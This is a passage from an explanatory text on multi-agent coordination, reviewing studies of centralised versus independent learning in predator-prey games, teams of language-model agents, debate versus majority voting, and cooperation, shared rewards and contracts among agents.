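In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026), Atif, Atif and colleagues returned to tables of values, which let them trace a difference to the learning method. Two predators chase two prey on a grid, with varying speeds and stamina. Each independent learner evaluates five actions, while central Q-learning evaluates a team's 25 joint actions and learns from the team's summed reward. The researchers trained predators and prey in every pairing of the two methods, for 200,000 episodes each.

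Central learning did worse as both predator and prey. Its predators took up to 18.2 steps longer to make two captures, and its prey lost up to 24.4 steps sooner. The disadvantage was statistically significant in 22 of 24 comparisons on a 5-by-5 grid and in all 24 on an 8-by-8 grid.

Part of the explanation is how the centrally trained agents chose their actions. Each agent averaged the values in the joint table over all of its partner's possible actions, as a joint-action learner does if it expects its partner to choose each action equally often. Atif and colleagues also tested predators that together took the best joint action in the table. On the small grid, with fast prey and unlimited stamina, these predators needed 23.7 steps, compared with 40.8 for the averaging predators. On the large grid, they were 6 to 15% slower than the averaging predators.

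The large grid has about 11.3 million possible states, compared with 280,000 on the small one. In 80 to 94% of their visits to a state on the large grid, the predators had never tried the joint action with the highest value in their table. All values started at zero and most rewards were negative, so untried actions looked better than familiar ones. Many untried actions were tied at zero, so the results depended heavily on the tie-breaking rule. When independent learners took the first action on the list and central learners chose at random, independent learning gave faster captures in most settings. When both chose at random, the ranking reversed in four of the six settings.

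The experiment also measured the effects of the shared reward and the joint table separately. On the small grid with equal speeds, giving independent learners their team's reward lengthened episodes by 3.3 steps, and adding the joint table lengthened them by another 4.3 steps. Predators and prey both changed method in this test, so the longer episodes could be due to worse predators or better prey. Since one predator can capture prey, the results are weak evidence about tasks that require teamwork.

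### Teams of language models

Language-model agents usually coordinate through written messages, without learning new policies together. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five ways of organising them:

- A single agent does the whole task and keeps all its observations in one context.
- Independent agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them or taking a vote.
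- Centralised agents work under an orchestrator, which divides the task and checks their reports.
- Decentralised agents debate with one another over several rounds to reach a consensus.
- Hybrid teams have an orchestrator and also exchange messages directly.

The single agent is the closest match to a central controller with complete information, since an orchestrator has only the information its subagents report. The independent agents aren't players in a non-cooperative game, because they all work on the same task.

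Kim and colleagues ran 260 configurations on six benchmarks, with the same prompts and tools for every arrangement. They tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For five of the benchmarks, the table gives the average success of a single agent and the change relative to it for three kinds of team.

| Task | One agent's success | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
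|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web navigation | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office work with 16 software tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

On the sixth benchmark, which involved command-line tasks, independent agents gained 1.7% and centralised ones lost 19.2%. The average change across all benchmarks and kinds of team was −0.3%.

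Financial analysis divides naturally among agents, since one can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. In the Minecraft task, by contrast, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see.

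The comparison shows the effect of team organisation only if every arrangement uses the same amount of computation. Kim and colleagues report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for every arrangement (a token is a short piece of text). But single agents achieved 3.1 times as many successes per thousand tokens as centralised teams, with almost the same success rate (46.6% and 46.3%). The centralised teams therefore seem to have used about three times as many tokens overall, even if their reasoning tokens were equal.

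Kim and colleagues estimate that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures come from records of the agents' work and measure the extra work that coordination failures caused, not how often teams failed. A team's failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's.

### Predicting when a team will help

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their results to predict how well an arrangement would perform. It explains about 37% of the variation in performance across held-out configurations ($R^2=0.373$). A much simpler model that uses only the language model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination add little. Each of these measures has the same value for an arrangement whatever the task, which limits what they could add.

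The full model correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for predictions from capability alone. But for three newer language models, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3.0, it wrongly predicted each time that hybrid teams would do best. It predicted that those teams would succeed on 56% of web navigation tasks, but they achieved 39 to 44%. Considerably more capable language models have been released since.

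The study's best-known result is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), presents this threshold as a practical rule for choosing an arrangement rather than a universal law. The rule correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. However, each combination had only 20 tasks, and both benchmarks in this check also supplied data for the fitted model.

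The threshold's location is also very uncertain. It is the point where a positive effect of adding agents cancels a negative effect that grows with the single agent's success. The positive effect is estimated at 0.040, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so it may not exist.

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with another language model playing the customer. They compared one agent with a centralised team of three built from the same model. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent used the tools and an adviser interpreted company policy. The team could write at most 5.0 to 6.3 times as many tokens per conversation as the single agent wrote in its median conversation.

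The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the technical checks, and about equally well in the other. The average loss in the main analysis was 28 percentage points. In the two combinations where the single agent scored clearly below 45%, which is where the rule predicts a gain from using a team, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

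A flaw in the team's design limits what can be concluded from this. Only the database agent had the descriptions of the tools, so the orchestrator planned without seeing them, and just 25% of its orders to change a record went through exactly as written. Letting it see the descriptions raised that share to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with this change. The losses may therefore come as much from poor information sharing as from dividing the work. Using a different simulated customer also changed the result in the combination nearest 45%, from a tie to a 10-point gain for the team.

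### Communication or extra computation

A team of five agents makes at least five attempts at a problem, so it may beat a single attempt even if the agents' messages are useless. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies to separate the effect of the messages from that of the extra attempts. A team had beaten a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared when the model could also answer several times and combine the results, for example by majority vote.

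One of the reviewed studies averaged accuracy over 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and five agents that debated reached 71.5%. A majority vote over the five agents' first answers, before any debate, reached 74.7%. The vote used less computation than the debate, so extra computation can't explain its advantage. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the independent agents' answers were not put to a vote, so their poor results are not evidence against independent attempts in general.

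Matching the number of answers is still not enough, because debaters also have to read one another's messages. If $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds and read everyone's previous message each time, the debate uses as many tokens as

$$KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

separate answers, where $r$ is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt. With five agents, two rounds and $r=1/2$, that is 20 answers. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own test on general-knowledge and reasoning questions, debate was 1.5 points less accurate than voting with equal tokens.

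A simple model explains why debate may help weak agents and harm strong ones. Suppose each round corrects 30% of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones. Agents who start at 60% accuracy rise to 66%, since $0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.3=0.66$. Agents who start at 90% fall to 84%. Accuracy moves towards 75% from either side, because at that level the corrections and the new mistakes balance. In general the balance is at

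$$p^* = \frac{c}{c+m},$$

where $c$ is the chance that a round corrects a wrong answer and $m$ the chance that it spoils a right one. Both chances depend on the task and the models, which is a reason to doubt that one threshold such as 45% applies everywhere. The model does assume that they stay the same however many of the other agents are right.

Messages can help more when agents hold different evidence. If everyone has the same evidence, discussion can help them think but can't add information about the answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tried a task that splits the evidence among the agents. Debate beat a pool of separate answers that used less compute, but the agents failed to use the evidence they could have shared, and debate did worse than both a version with mismatched messages and random guessing among the four options.

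*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) also reports that models which do well alone often do worse when they collaborate. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), the computer scientist Diyi Yang says the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work.

### When payoffs differ

In all these tests the members of a team want the same result. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) relaxed this condition slightly. Its language-model agents neither lost nor gained anything by helping one another, and they had explicit instructions to cooperate. More capable models were not reliably more cooperative, and OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result.

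An agent that cares only about its own payoff is indifferent here between helping and not helping, so refusing to help is also an equilibrium. Even a tiny payment for sharing would make helping the better choice. Yadav and colleagues tried such payments. They also tried explicit protocols for sharing, because an agent may be willing to help but not know how.

Sharing rewards doesn't always align incentives. In simulated hunts with several predators and one prey, predators that shared the reward for a catch did worse than predators rewarded individually, especially in large groups and when the penalty for acting was high. A predator that gets a share of every catch but bears the full penalty for its own actions has a reason to let the others chase. Its payoff would match the group's only if the predators shared the penalties too.

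Piatti and colleagues (2024) studied communication in a setting much like the resource game. Five language-model agents fished from a shared lake, whose remaining stock could double each month up to a limit. After each month's fishing, they could discuss how much to take. The researchers also ran versions with a shared pasture and with pollution. Across the three scenarios, most of the 15 models tested failed to sustain the resource, and even the best kept it going in fewer than 54% of runs. Without the discussions, the agents overused the resource more. Talk therefore helped even though nothing held the agents to what they said, as in the three users' game when it is repeated, though not when it is played only once.

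Enforceable contracts can help even when agents' rewards conflict. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let reinforcement learners voluntarily agree to binding transfers of reward, and tested them in simple games and in simulations of traffic, pollution and a common resource. The game and each agent's own rewards stayed the same with and without contracts, so the comparison isolated the effect of contracting. Contracts generally raised the group's total reward. They also proved that if agents observe everything and can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every equilibrium with credible threats maximizes that total.

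This seems to contradict Alger's result, in which the three users could have binding agreements and still remain at 3 each. The results differ because the users negotiate differently. Suppose one user proposes a contract that takes effect only if the other two accept. It requires everyone to draw 2, with a heavy fine for breaking it, and the other two each pay the proposer slightly less than 3. They accept because they keep slightly more than the 9 they would earn without a contract. The proposer earns almost 18, so it has no reason to leave the group at 3 each. Together the users earn 36, but nearly all of the gain goes to the proposer.
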